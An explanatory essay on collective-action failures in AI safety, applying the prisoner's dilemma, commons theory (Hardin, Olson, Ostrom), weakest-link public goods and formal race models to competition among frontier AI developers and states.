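# Collective-action failures in AI safety: bad actors and structural explanations

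## Bad actors, structures and the basic ideas of collective action

A collective-action failure is an outcome that nobody involved wants but that their separate decisions produce. Economists and political scientists have long used the idea to explain overfished seas, polluted lakes and arms races. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use it to explain how frontier developers behave. Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

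The conduct of AI companies needs explaining because their leaders describe their own product as dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, names loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. He adds that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes these risks worse. Anthropic is still building AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the three men racing hardest to build superhuman AI. It reported that all three had now called in writing for regulation.

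In the World Economic Forum's transcript of a January 2026 discussion at Davos, Hassabis says that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would take coordination. Amodei says he prefers Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years until human-level AI to his own of one or two, and asks why they can't slow down to it. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, replies, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei says they can't, because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement that binds both sides would be very hard to enforce.

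### Two kinds of explanation

A bad-actor explanation attributes a harm to the malice, greed or recklessness of identifiable people. On this view, AI companies' chief executives want money and power, and use talk of adversaries as an excuse. A structural explanation attributes the harm to the positions people hold and the incentives they face, so other people in the same positions would probably have caused it too.

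Most commentators use both bad actors and structures as explanations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives and thinks a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' cash will bring the worst possible outcomes. He also points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public with talk of a $30 trillion market.

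One can separate the two claims with the substitution test, which means asking whether the outcome would change if different people held the same positions. If another chief executive of Anthropic, with the same investors and rivals, would have trained much the same models on much the same dates, then Amodei's character explains little about the race. Nobody can run this experiment, and the answer depends on which outcome one means. A different chief executive might leave the race as it was and still double the company's spending on safety.

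The philosopher Alan Garfinkel explained in 1981 why both kinds of account can be true at once. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, builds on his example. A teacher of 50 students decides before the final exam that there will be one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final and gets the A. She got it because her final was the best in the class; an excellent final would have earned her a B if Bob had written a better one. Only one student got an A because the teacher grades on a curve, and no fact about Mary has any bearing on that. With three possible grades per student, there are 3^50 ways to grade the class, about 7 × 10^23. The curve allows only about 3 × 10^15 of them, fewer than one in 200 million, regardless of what the students write.

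"Mary worked hard" and "there was only ever going to be one A" are compatible explanations, as long as the first is used to explain why Mary got the A and the second to explain why only one student did. Similarly, particular people and their decisions may well explain why Anthropic is ahead in AI, but they may not explain why there is a race.

Haslanger separates a position from whoever occupies it, and her example also shows a limit of structural explanation. She imagines a couple, Lisa and Larry, equal in talent and education, who have a baby in a place where they cannot afford decent childcare and where women earn on average 75% of what men earn. Lisa gives up her job. Haslanger argues that Lisa had no other real option as a mother and spouse within that system, though as an individual she could have walked out. The explanation assumes that somebody occupies the position. For a developer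 that is a large assumption, since nobody has to found or run an AI company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all, which the pressure on people who are already racing does not settle.

### Payoffs, equilibria and the prisoner's dilemma

A small example from *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) helps introduce the vocabulary of collective action. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $1 a month. A filter that stops the waste costs $300 a month. Each farm therefore makes $700 a month if they all run filters and nothing if none of them do.

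A *payoff* is what a participant gets from an outcome, counting everything the participant cares about. A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the others do. Here the farmer's best response is to switch his filter off, however many of the other 999 filters are running, because that saves him $300 and costs him $1 in dirtier water. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. The only equilibrium on this lake has no filters and no profits. The cause is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that a choice places on people other than the one who makes it. One unfiltered farm does $999 of damage a month to its neighbours, and its owner pays none of it.

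Clean water in the lake is a *public good* because it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it, and one farm can enjoy it without leaving less for the next. A stock of wild fish would be a *common-pool resource* because it is hard to fence off and every fish that one boat catches leaves fewer for the others. A published method for making AI models safer is a public good, and Amodei counts on rivals adopting the methods that Anthropic publishes.

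A race here is a competition in which each side gains by being ahead and can move faster by giving up some safety. With two developers, the whole problem fits in a table. Each developer chooses between staying safe and racing, and each cell lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second.

| | B stays safe | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays safe** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

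A does better by racing whatever B does. If B stays safe, A gets 3 by staying safe and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by staying safe and 2 by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though each would prefer the 3 it would get if both stayed safe. A developer that stops racing alone drops to 1, and even if both were staying safe, either could get 5 by switching to racing. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

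Neither developer in the table is wicked, stupid or badly informed. Payoffs include whatever the players care about, so a chief executive who is very worried about AI risk can have these same payoffs if he believes that a careless rival in the lead would be even worse. The table also leaves out the effects on everyone else. When A switches from safety to racing while B stays safe, A gains 2 and B loses 2, and any harm to the rest of the world is in addition to B's loss.

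Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), calls the developers' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* had used the same term in January. As evidence, Transformer cited Hassabis, who was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined and said "I think so." His answer fits the table, but it fits an assurance game equally well, in which each player prefers to cooperate if confident that the other will, because he did not say whether he would cheat on a pause that others were keeping.

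Amodei's numbers may be different again. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build AI safely. He wants pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without necessarily stopping. A person with those views is trapped into moving faster than he wants, but not into building AI, which he would choose to do anyway.

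### How the idea entered AI safety

Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* on his blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch is a devouring god of machinery and money. In the AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Moloch*, Ruby and Ravid define the term as a personification of the forces that push competing individuals into a bad equilibrium that no individual can escape by acting alone. In their example, a scientist spends more and more hours on grant applications because everyone else does, and ends up with no more grant money than before.

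Alexander describes a general mechanism in which people competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else of value. "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Everyone ends up with about the same relative standing as before, but worse off. He applies this to arms races, overpopulation, farm subsidies and a dozen other cases. He grants that some capitalists are greedy, but argues that in a fierce enough market anyone who refuses to do the bad thing loses to someone who will. He is therefore claiming that the substitution test would leave the outcome unchanged.

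The essay builds to the idea that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could act as a "Gardener" that looks after human values and permanently ends such competitions. The essay became popular among AI safety researchers. The Alignment Forum's entry collects later work on the theme, including Andrew Critch's essay on how a world with many AI systems could fail without any single system being at fault.

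The blogger at Nintil went through Alexander's cases and found most of them less hopeless than they look. People, including actual prisoners, do cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. Most real dilemmas repeat, so a cheat has to face the same partners again. Rivals can also merge, as PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000 after working themselves to exhaustion against each other. Incentives don't fully determine behavior either, since nobody expects Liberia to become like Finland just by adopting Finland's incentives.

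Part of this reply is weak when applied to the table above. Nintil suggests that traps like these loosen if people are 95% selfish instead of 100%, but both developers still race if each adds 5% of its rival's payoff to its own. Racing is then worth 5.05 against a safe rival, compared with 3.15 for staying safe, and 2.10 against a racing rival, compared with 1.25. A developer would have to value its rival's payoff at a third of its own before it stayed safe against a racing rival, and as much as its own before it stopped wanting to exploit a safe one. Concern for the billions of people the table leaves out could have a much larger effect, since a little weight on each adds up. Repetition also helps, but only while there is a next round in which to punish a cheat, and there might not be one after the accident that AI developers fear most.

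The reply is stronger on perfect competition. Alexander's businessmen have no choice because any kindness would bankrupt them. Real companies have some slack, and Nintil suspects that many sweatshop owners treat workers badly because they don't much care about them, which would be a bad-actor explanation rather than a structural one. There are only a handful of frontier developers, far fewer than the thousand fish farms in Alexander's example. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He isn't a neutral source, but if he is right, competition does not determine everything a developer does, and its leaders are responsible for the choices they still have.

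Five years after Alexander's essay, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) brought the structural view into AI policy with *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They wrote that analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the criminal or the faulty system. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology and competition affect each other and, through that, what people do. They argued that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

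Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Under the older scheme this was an accident, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe show the career and market pressures behind it. Their structural account is consistent with the fact that particular engineers turned off the brake, and they offer their perspective as a complement to the others.

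Their thought experiment also differs slightly from the substitution test. They imagine one agent *acting* differently and ask whether the danger falls. The substitution test is whether a different person in the same position *would* act differently. The answers can differ. In a race between two companies, one company's decision to stop might greatly reduce the danger, even if every plausible chief executive would decide against it.

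### Who is in the race

Developers are the most visible participants, but the pressure on them comes from people in other positions. Investors have funded what Axios calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40% of the American stock market tied to hopes for AI, and a slowdown would cost them money. Employees have some power over their companies because few other people can do the work. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which acknowledges "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Governments could order all the companies under their authority to slow down together, but American officials fear handing the lead to China.

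That makes at least two games, one inside the other, because companies race each other within a country and countries race each other. At the World Economic Forum session in Davos, Amodei said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between "me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. But by September he was writing that some useful forms of coordination among companies in democratic countries are legally difficult and will need government support.

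## Safety as a shared good: commons, free riding and the weakest link

The farmers on Alexander's lake foul the water because each bears little of the harm from his own waste. The biologist Garrett Hardin had already made this argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds when he sells the animal, a gain that Hardin puts at nearly +1. The animal also eats grass that the other cattle need, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. He gains overall, so he adds the animal and then another, and the other herdsmen do the same until the grass is gone.

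Hardin's numbers need a small correction, because an animal that brings in 1 and does 1 of damage leaves the herdsmen as a group about where they were. The group loses only if the damage exceeds the gain, but the owner can still profit when it does. If ten herdsmen share the damage equally, each will add an animal that brings in 1 and does 9 of damage, because his own share is only 0.9. With a hundred herdsmen, the owner would still gain from an animal that does 99 of damage.

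Hardin thought private property had dealt with the problem for land, since the owner of a fenced field bears all the damage his cattle do to it. Nobody can fence the air or a river, so for those he wanted laws or taxes that make cleaning up cheaper than polluting. He called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and some of his examples are as mild as parking meters. He had little faith in appeals to conscience. Voluntary taxes, he wrote, would favor people without a conscience. Critics often raise the same objection to an AI developer slowing down alone.

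### Olson on large and small groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued against the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. Suppose an industry of many small firms would profit from a tariff. Somebody has to pay for the lobbying, but the tariff would raise the prices that all the firms can charge, including those that paid nothing. One firm's contribution is too small to decide whether the lobby succeeds, so a self-interested owner keeps his money even if he is convinced the tariff is a good idea. Economists call this free riding.

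The result depends on how much of the benefit one member gets. If a good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, a member who receives a fraction F of that value gains by paying the full cost whenever F × V is greater than C. Suppose a method for catching deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and would save developers $100 million in total. Five equal developers would each save $20 million, so any one of them could sensibly pay for it alone. If it cost $30 million, none would pay for it alone, but two that split the cost would each come out $5 million ahead. A thousand equal developers would each save $100,000, and nobody would notice whether any one of them had contributed.

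Olson calls these groups privileged, intermediate and latent. He expects a privileged group to get its collective good and a latent group to go without, unless something else makes its members contribute. He thinks theory gives no definite answer for the intermediate group, because its members notice and can respond to what the others do. Even groups that provide some of the good usually provide too little, since each member considers only its own share of the benefit when deciding how much to contribute. Small members also tend to rely on the biggest ones to contribute more than their share.

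Olson's remedy for the latent group is the *selective incentive*, a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. Labor unions were one of his major examples. Because a wage rise goes to every worker in the plant, he concluded that most unions can't survive without some form of compulsory membership. A professional association might offer cheap insurance to members only. Most AI safety goods probably put frontier developers in the intermediate group, where Olson's theory does not predict failure.

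Olson also considered a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign it. If nearly everyone must sign, each member can expect the rest to bring the pledge into effect and has no reason to sign. If everyone must sign, any member can block the pledge and hold out for a bribe. Hassabis's condition for a pause, that every company and country join, would let the least willing of them veto it.

### What Ostrom found in the field

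The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying whether people in the herdsman's position are really stuck, and found that often they aren't. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) point out that a common-pool resource may belong to a government, an individual or a group that can keep others out, or to nobody, which is called open access. Hardin's "pasture open to all" is open access, and Ostrom and her colleagues agree with him that valuable resources in that condition deteriorate. But many real commons belong to a village or an association that decides who may graze there and how much, and Hardin treated those as if they had no rules either.

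Their article compares grassland in Mongolia, northern China and southern Siberia. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group property and seasonal movements, and about a tenth of its section was degraded. Russia had imposed state collectives with permanent settlements, and about three-quarters of its section was degraded. China had tried collectives and then divided the land among households, and more than a third of its section was degraded. The three countries differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

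The evidence from Nepal is stronger. At Chiregad, the government replaced five irrigation systems, which farmers had built from mud, stone and trees, with a modern one that never reliably watered more than two of the villages. The designers had studied the engineering but ignored the farmers' rules for sharing water and work. A statistical comparison of Nepalese systems, which controlled for their size, the slope of the land, farmers' incomes and other water sources, also found that less water reached the far end of government-owned systems.

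*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) compares two fisheries off the coast of Maine. Lobster fishers had their own institutions and strongly influenced the state's rules, and they obeyed the rules. Officials managed the ground fishery using models that the fishers didn't believe. Compliance there was fairly low, and the stock declined. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern think the lobster rules probably saved the lobster fishery, but they don't credit the rules with the boom in catches after 1986.

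Ostrom looked for specific rules that the successful communities had in common and couldn't find any. What she found were eight broader regularities, which she called design principles:

1. **Boundaries.** People know who may use the resource and where it ends, so a user who holds back isn't just leaving more for outsiders.
2. **Fit.** The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more also put in more work or money. This keeps the rules workable and makes them seem fair.
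3. **Collective choice.** Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them, which brings in their knowledge of the resource.
4. **Monitoring.** Monitors who are users themselves, or who answer to users, watch both the resource and people's behavior. Each user can then restrain himself without fearing that he is the only one.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** A first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones, so that one lapse doesn't drive out somebody who would otherwise cooperate.
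6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** A quick local hearing stops an argument over what a rule means from becoming a reason to ignore it.
7. **The right to organize.** The government accepts that users can make their own rules, so an offender can't simply get officials to overturn them.
8. **Nested layers.** Small groups handle local matters inside larger bodies that handle what crosses between them, such as a river that several villages use.

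The principles work together in groups whose members have different motives. Ostrom and colleagues describe some users who never cooperate, some who cooperate only if assured that others won't exploit them, some who cooperate first in the hope that others will follow, and perhaps a few true altruists. Cooperation can start and spread if there aren't too many users who never cooperate. Monitoring and penalties matter most to the users who need assurance, because they are playing an assurance game.

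Limits on total use are not enough. In the north Pacific halibut fishery, catch limits protected the fish for decades, but boats still raced each other for shares of the permitted catch. The race wasted money, endangered crews and gave consumers worse fish. A limit on the overall pace of AI progress could have the same flaw if it left developers to fight over shares of the permitted progress.

### What AI developers use up and what they under-supply

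Some AI safety is an ordinary private good. Customers will pay more for a model that doesn't delete their files, so its maker has a reason to prevent that whatever its rivals do. Other parts pose collective action problems. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, sorts these problems by whether individual and group interests diverge, whether non-payers can be excluded, whether use reduces the supply, and whether success depends on one actor or many.

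Public trust is a shared resource that AI developers can use up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant whose partial meltdown in 1979 hurt the whole industry. It argues that an AI equivalent could destroy public trust and bring on an "AI winter", a period in which money and interest leave the field. An insurance mandate might therefore raise developers' expected profits as well as public welfare. Five equal companies would each bear a fifth of the lost trust, which gives them a much stronger reason for care than the fish farmer's thousandth. But they would still leave most of the harm to everyone else out of their calculations.

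Time passes whether or not anyone uses it, but developers can use up the margin between what AI can do and what people can safely handle. In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk increases with the distance above the threshold, but each further step adds no more risk than the one before. A firm already far above the threshold may therefore have less reason to forgo its next step than a firm about to cross it.

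The fixed rate is a strong assumption. If researchers learn more about safety by studying more capable models, faster progress at the frontier also raises the threshold, and racing uses less of the margin than the model implies. The commons comparison also works only if one company's advance brings dangerous capabilities forward. If a rival would have made the same advance a month later, the company has brought them forward by only a month.

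Using published safety research doesn't deplete it, and the worry is that developers produce too little of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that free riding causes systematic underinvestment in safety even when everyone recognizes the benefits. That follows from the theory, though the theory doesn't show how large the shortfall is. Companies do publish safety work, and they have selective incentives to do so, whether or not anyone designed them. They get some private benefit from publishing, such as a better reputation and an easier time hiring researchers who want to publish.

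Companies have less reason to share incident reports. A company that describes its own model's failure suffers embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its rivals can learn from the report without disclosing anything themselves. One answer would be to let developers read the shared reports only if they file their own. De Neufville notes that interests are typically easy to align when a good can be restricted to contributors and isn't depleted by use, and a members-only collection would meet both conditions. But it would be a poor substitute for publication because it would hide the reports from outside researchers and the public.

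### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

Free riding is worse for some public goods than for others, partly because individual contributions combine in different ways. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two alternatives, in which the amount equals either the largest single contribution or the smallest. If three developers put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, the result is 16 under the total-effort rule, 9 under the best-effort rule and 2 under the weakest-link rule. One more unit from the most careful developer raises the first two results but not the third.

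- **Total effort:** A shared stock of incident reports grows with every report, whoever files it.
- **Best effort:** If one team finds and publishes a reliable way to make very capable models safe, everybody has it, and the other teams' failed attempts don't matter.
- **Weakest link:** Someone who wants an AI model's help with a biological weapon, and whom four developers' models refuse, needs only the fifth.

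Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the total-effort case, under-provision is worse for best-effort goods and considerably milder for weakest-link ones. Everyone can wait for somebody else to provide a best-effort good, but whoever contributes least to a weakest-link good lowers the result for himself too, so he can't free ride on the others. Hirshleifer thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction with people who chose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

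This result is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because it depends on participants wanting roughly the same amount of safety. A developer that cares little about safety will set a low level, and the others then have less reason to exceed it. Adding developers also makes it more likely that at least one will be careless. If each has an independent 90% chance of being careful enough, all the developers in a group of five will be careful enough 59% of the time, and all those in a group of twenty only 12% of the time. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find that international cooperation often involves "weaker-link" goods, where the lowest contribution counts most but the others still count for something. For instance, good defenses against a pathogen would help even if one AI developer's filters failed.

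The distinction also applies to discovering a safety method and using it. Discovery is mostly a best-effort problem, and a government or a rich donor can fix much of it by paying one good team. Use is closer to a weakest-link problem, since publishing a method helps only developers willing to adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that existing methods, if used, could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't suffice without stronger incentives to use them.

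### How frontier AI compares with Ostrom's successes

Dietz and colleagues list five conditions that make a commons easier to govern: easy monitoring, moderate rates of change, frequent face-to-face contact, an easy way to keep outsiders out, and users who support enforcement. Few places have all five. Frontier AI meets the contact condition reasonably well, at least within the United States, because there are few companies and their leaders know each other. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out is the kind of trust that the fishers Ostrom studied relied on, but because of the legal obstacles he describes, the companies only partly have the right to organize.

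The boundary is less secure. The cost of training keeps most outsiders away from the frontier, but Chinese developers are already close enough to worry American ones. Ending chip sales to China, which Amodei raised at Davos, would in effect be a boundary rule, but it would work only as long as the excluded developers couldn't otherwise get or make enough chips.

Monitoring is a bigger problem. Dietz and colleagues remark that trees are easier to monitor than fish, and AI training is more like fish in this respect. Developers can test the models their rivals release, but they can't readily see what those rivals are training or which precautions they have skipped. Inspection might change that. Enforcement has at least stated support, since the leaders of three frontier developers have called for regulation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of the AI safety and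 AI ethics literatures, found that researchers who write about racing largely agree that competition undermines precautions. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

Speed may be the biggest difference. Many of Ostrom's communities had generations to adjust their rules, while Amodei expects human-level AI in a year or two. Government rules haven't been very stable either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 US order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but ended when the administration changed.

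Global resources can be governed successfully, though Ostrom (2008) acknowledges that this has been harder than governing local ones. Dietz and colleagues count the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a success. Concentrations of those chemicals had been rising faster than those of carbon dioxide but later leveled off.

High stakes are a harder problem for Ostrom's approach. Ostrom and colleagues argue that when many communities experiment with their own rules, any one of them may still ruin its resource, but they are much less likely to all fail at once. That protection disappears if one developer's failure can harm the whole world. Graduated sanctions also depend on everyone surviving the first offence. Ostrom's approach therefore suits frequent, smaller failures, such as unreported incidents or skipped tests, better than rare catastrophes. For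 this reason, de Neufville's conclusion that AI needs a mix of regulation, markets and self-organization seems right. Developers can work out reporting rules among themselves, but a rule against the most dangerous training runs would need an outside authority to enforce it from the first violation.

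## Models of a race between speed and safety

In the prisoner's dilemma table, each developer could only stay safe or race. Real developers decide how much safety to give up, and the table doesn't show how much they will give up or what would reduce that amount. Economists and philosophers have built models that do, at least for idealized developers who always choose their best response.

These models assume that safety slows a developer down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common name for this slowdown, the "alignment tax", and cites AI companies that shut down their safety teams as evidence that developers keep the tax as low as they can. The closures don't show that competition was the reason, since a chief executive who had no rivals and didn't care about safety might have shut down the same teams. A model can rule out indifference by assuming that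 all developers fear a catastrophe, so that any remaining danger comes from the competition.

### When skill and corner-cutting decide the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The team with the highest c − s wins. Only the winner finishes its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

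A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can have a high e without hating its rivals, for example if it believes that a rival's AI would entrench a dictatorship.

The maximum μ measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. At μ = 2, the gap between the most and least capable teams possible is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. When μ is close to 0, skill counts for little compared with corner-cutting, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

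The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es, so the cut gains it εes/μ. But if the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, and that costs it ε/n. The two are equal when

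s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Frontier developers now know much more about where they stand, which makes the other two cases more relevant.

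If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the fewest safety precautions. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The danger then comes from a weak team winning, which can happen only if all the others are even weaker.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the best team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by dropping to s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. The leader therefore takes full precautions when it is far ahead and almost none when it is barely ahead.

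The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. In that case, with μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

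In the model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This result attracted the most interest, since one might expect well-informed teams to make fewer mistakes. But more information doesn't always increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public.

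The model's weakest assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still finish first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. It defines the decisiveness of a race as how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When neither state knows its capability, safety is μ/(2eK), again up to a maximum of 1. K is 1 in a race without luck and shrinks toward 0 as luck matters more, so luck makes the race safer. Without luck, the formula is the same as the two-team formula of Armstrong and colleagues.

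Luck also changes the result about information. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually less risky than private information. The warning about public information in *Racing to the Precipice* holds mainly for races in which a tiny lead settles the outcome, so it is not a general argument for secrecy.

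Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions have a larger effect on everyone's safety relative to the winner's.

### When the loosest technology sets the danger

The economist Mattias Polborn carries that last idea further. In Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, every developer finishes a product and then competes with it, and the least restrained product determines the danger for all of them. This is the weakest-link structure from the previous section with a prize added for being the weak link. Each player's payoff is

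U = [1 − F(xmax)] × π × x^α / Σx^α − F(xmax).

- The player's choice is x, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. For an AI developer, x might be how much the AI may do on its own. A higher x makes the technology both stronger and more dangerous.
- The loosest level that anyone chooses is xmax, and F(xmax) is the probability that it causes a catastrophe. Somewhere there is a critical level that triggers the catastrophe, the same for everybody, but nobody knows where it is.
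- A catastrophe costs every player 1, which gives the −F(xmax) at the end. The factor 1 − F(xmax) is the chance that everyone survives to compete.
- The fraction x^α / Σx^α is the player's chance of winning, where Σx^α adds up x^α for all the players. The exponent α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. At α = 0 the contest is a lottery, and at a very high α the strongest technology almost always wins.
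- The value of winning is π, measured against the catastrophe. A player with π = 0.1 thinks winning is a tenth as good as the catastrophe is bad. Surviving without winning is worth 0.

If a player is more restrained than a rival, it can loosen its technology to the rival's level and raise its chance of winning without changing xmax or the risk. Every player below xmax will therefore loosen, so in any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same x, even if some fear a catastrophe far more than others do.

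#### A worked example

In one example, two developers each value winning at 0.1, and α = 50. Levels up to x = 1 carry no risk of catastrophe. Above that, the risk is F(x) = x − 1, so it is 5% at x = 1.05. If both developers stay at x = 1, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.05.

Now one of them loosens to 1.01. Because 1.01^50 is about 1.64, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%. Its payoff is 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.62 − 0.01, or about 0.052, a little better than before. Its rival's payoff drops to 0.027, but the rival can raise it to 0.040 by matching the 1.01, which adds no risk. Both are then worse off than when they started, and each can again gain by loosening slightly further.

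The developers stop loosening safety when the next small step loses as much as it gains. If both are at x, loosening raises a developer's chance of winning at a rate of α/(4x), but winning is worth something only if everyone survives, so the gain is (2 − x) × 0.1 × 50/(4x). Each unit of added risk lowers the developer's expected payoff by 1.05, which is 1 for the catastrophe plus the 0.05 it expected to win. Setting the two equal gives x = 2.5/2.3, or about 1.087. The risk of catastrophe is then 8.7%, and each developer's payoff is 0.913 × 0.05 − 0.087, or about −0.04, compared with +0.05 if neither had loosened.

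When the payoff is negative, as it is once the risk passes 4.8%, each developer would rather have no chance at the prize and no danger. But a developer that gives up while its rival stays at 1.087 gets no prize and still faces the full 8.7% risk, for a payoff of −0.087.

The 8.7% risk is the lowest that can last. Any looser level of restraint is also an equilibrium, including none at all, because nobody gains by being careful when a rival isn't. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in assuming that players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, which is optimistic for companies that distrust each other.

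The figure also depends heavily on α. With α at 42 or below, both developers could stay at the completely safe level. At α = 100, the lowest lasting risk would be 41%. Polborn proves that for any positive value of winning, if the contest is decisive enough, the only equilibrium is maximal recklessness. Developers may therefore act recklessly even if they fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win.

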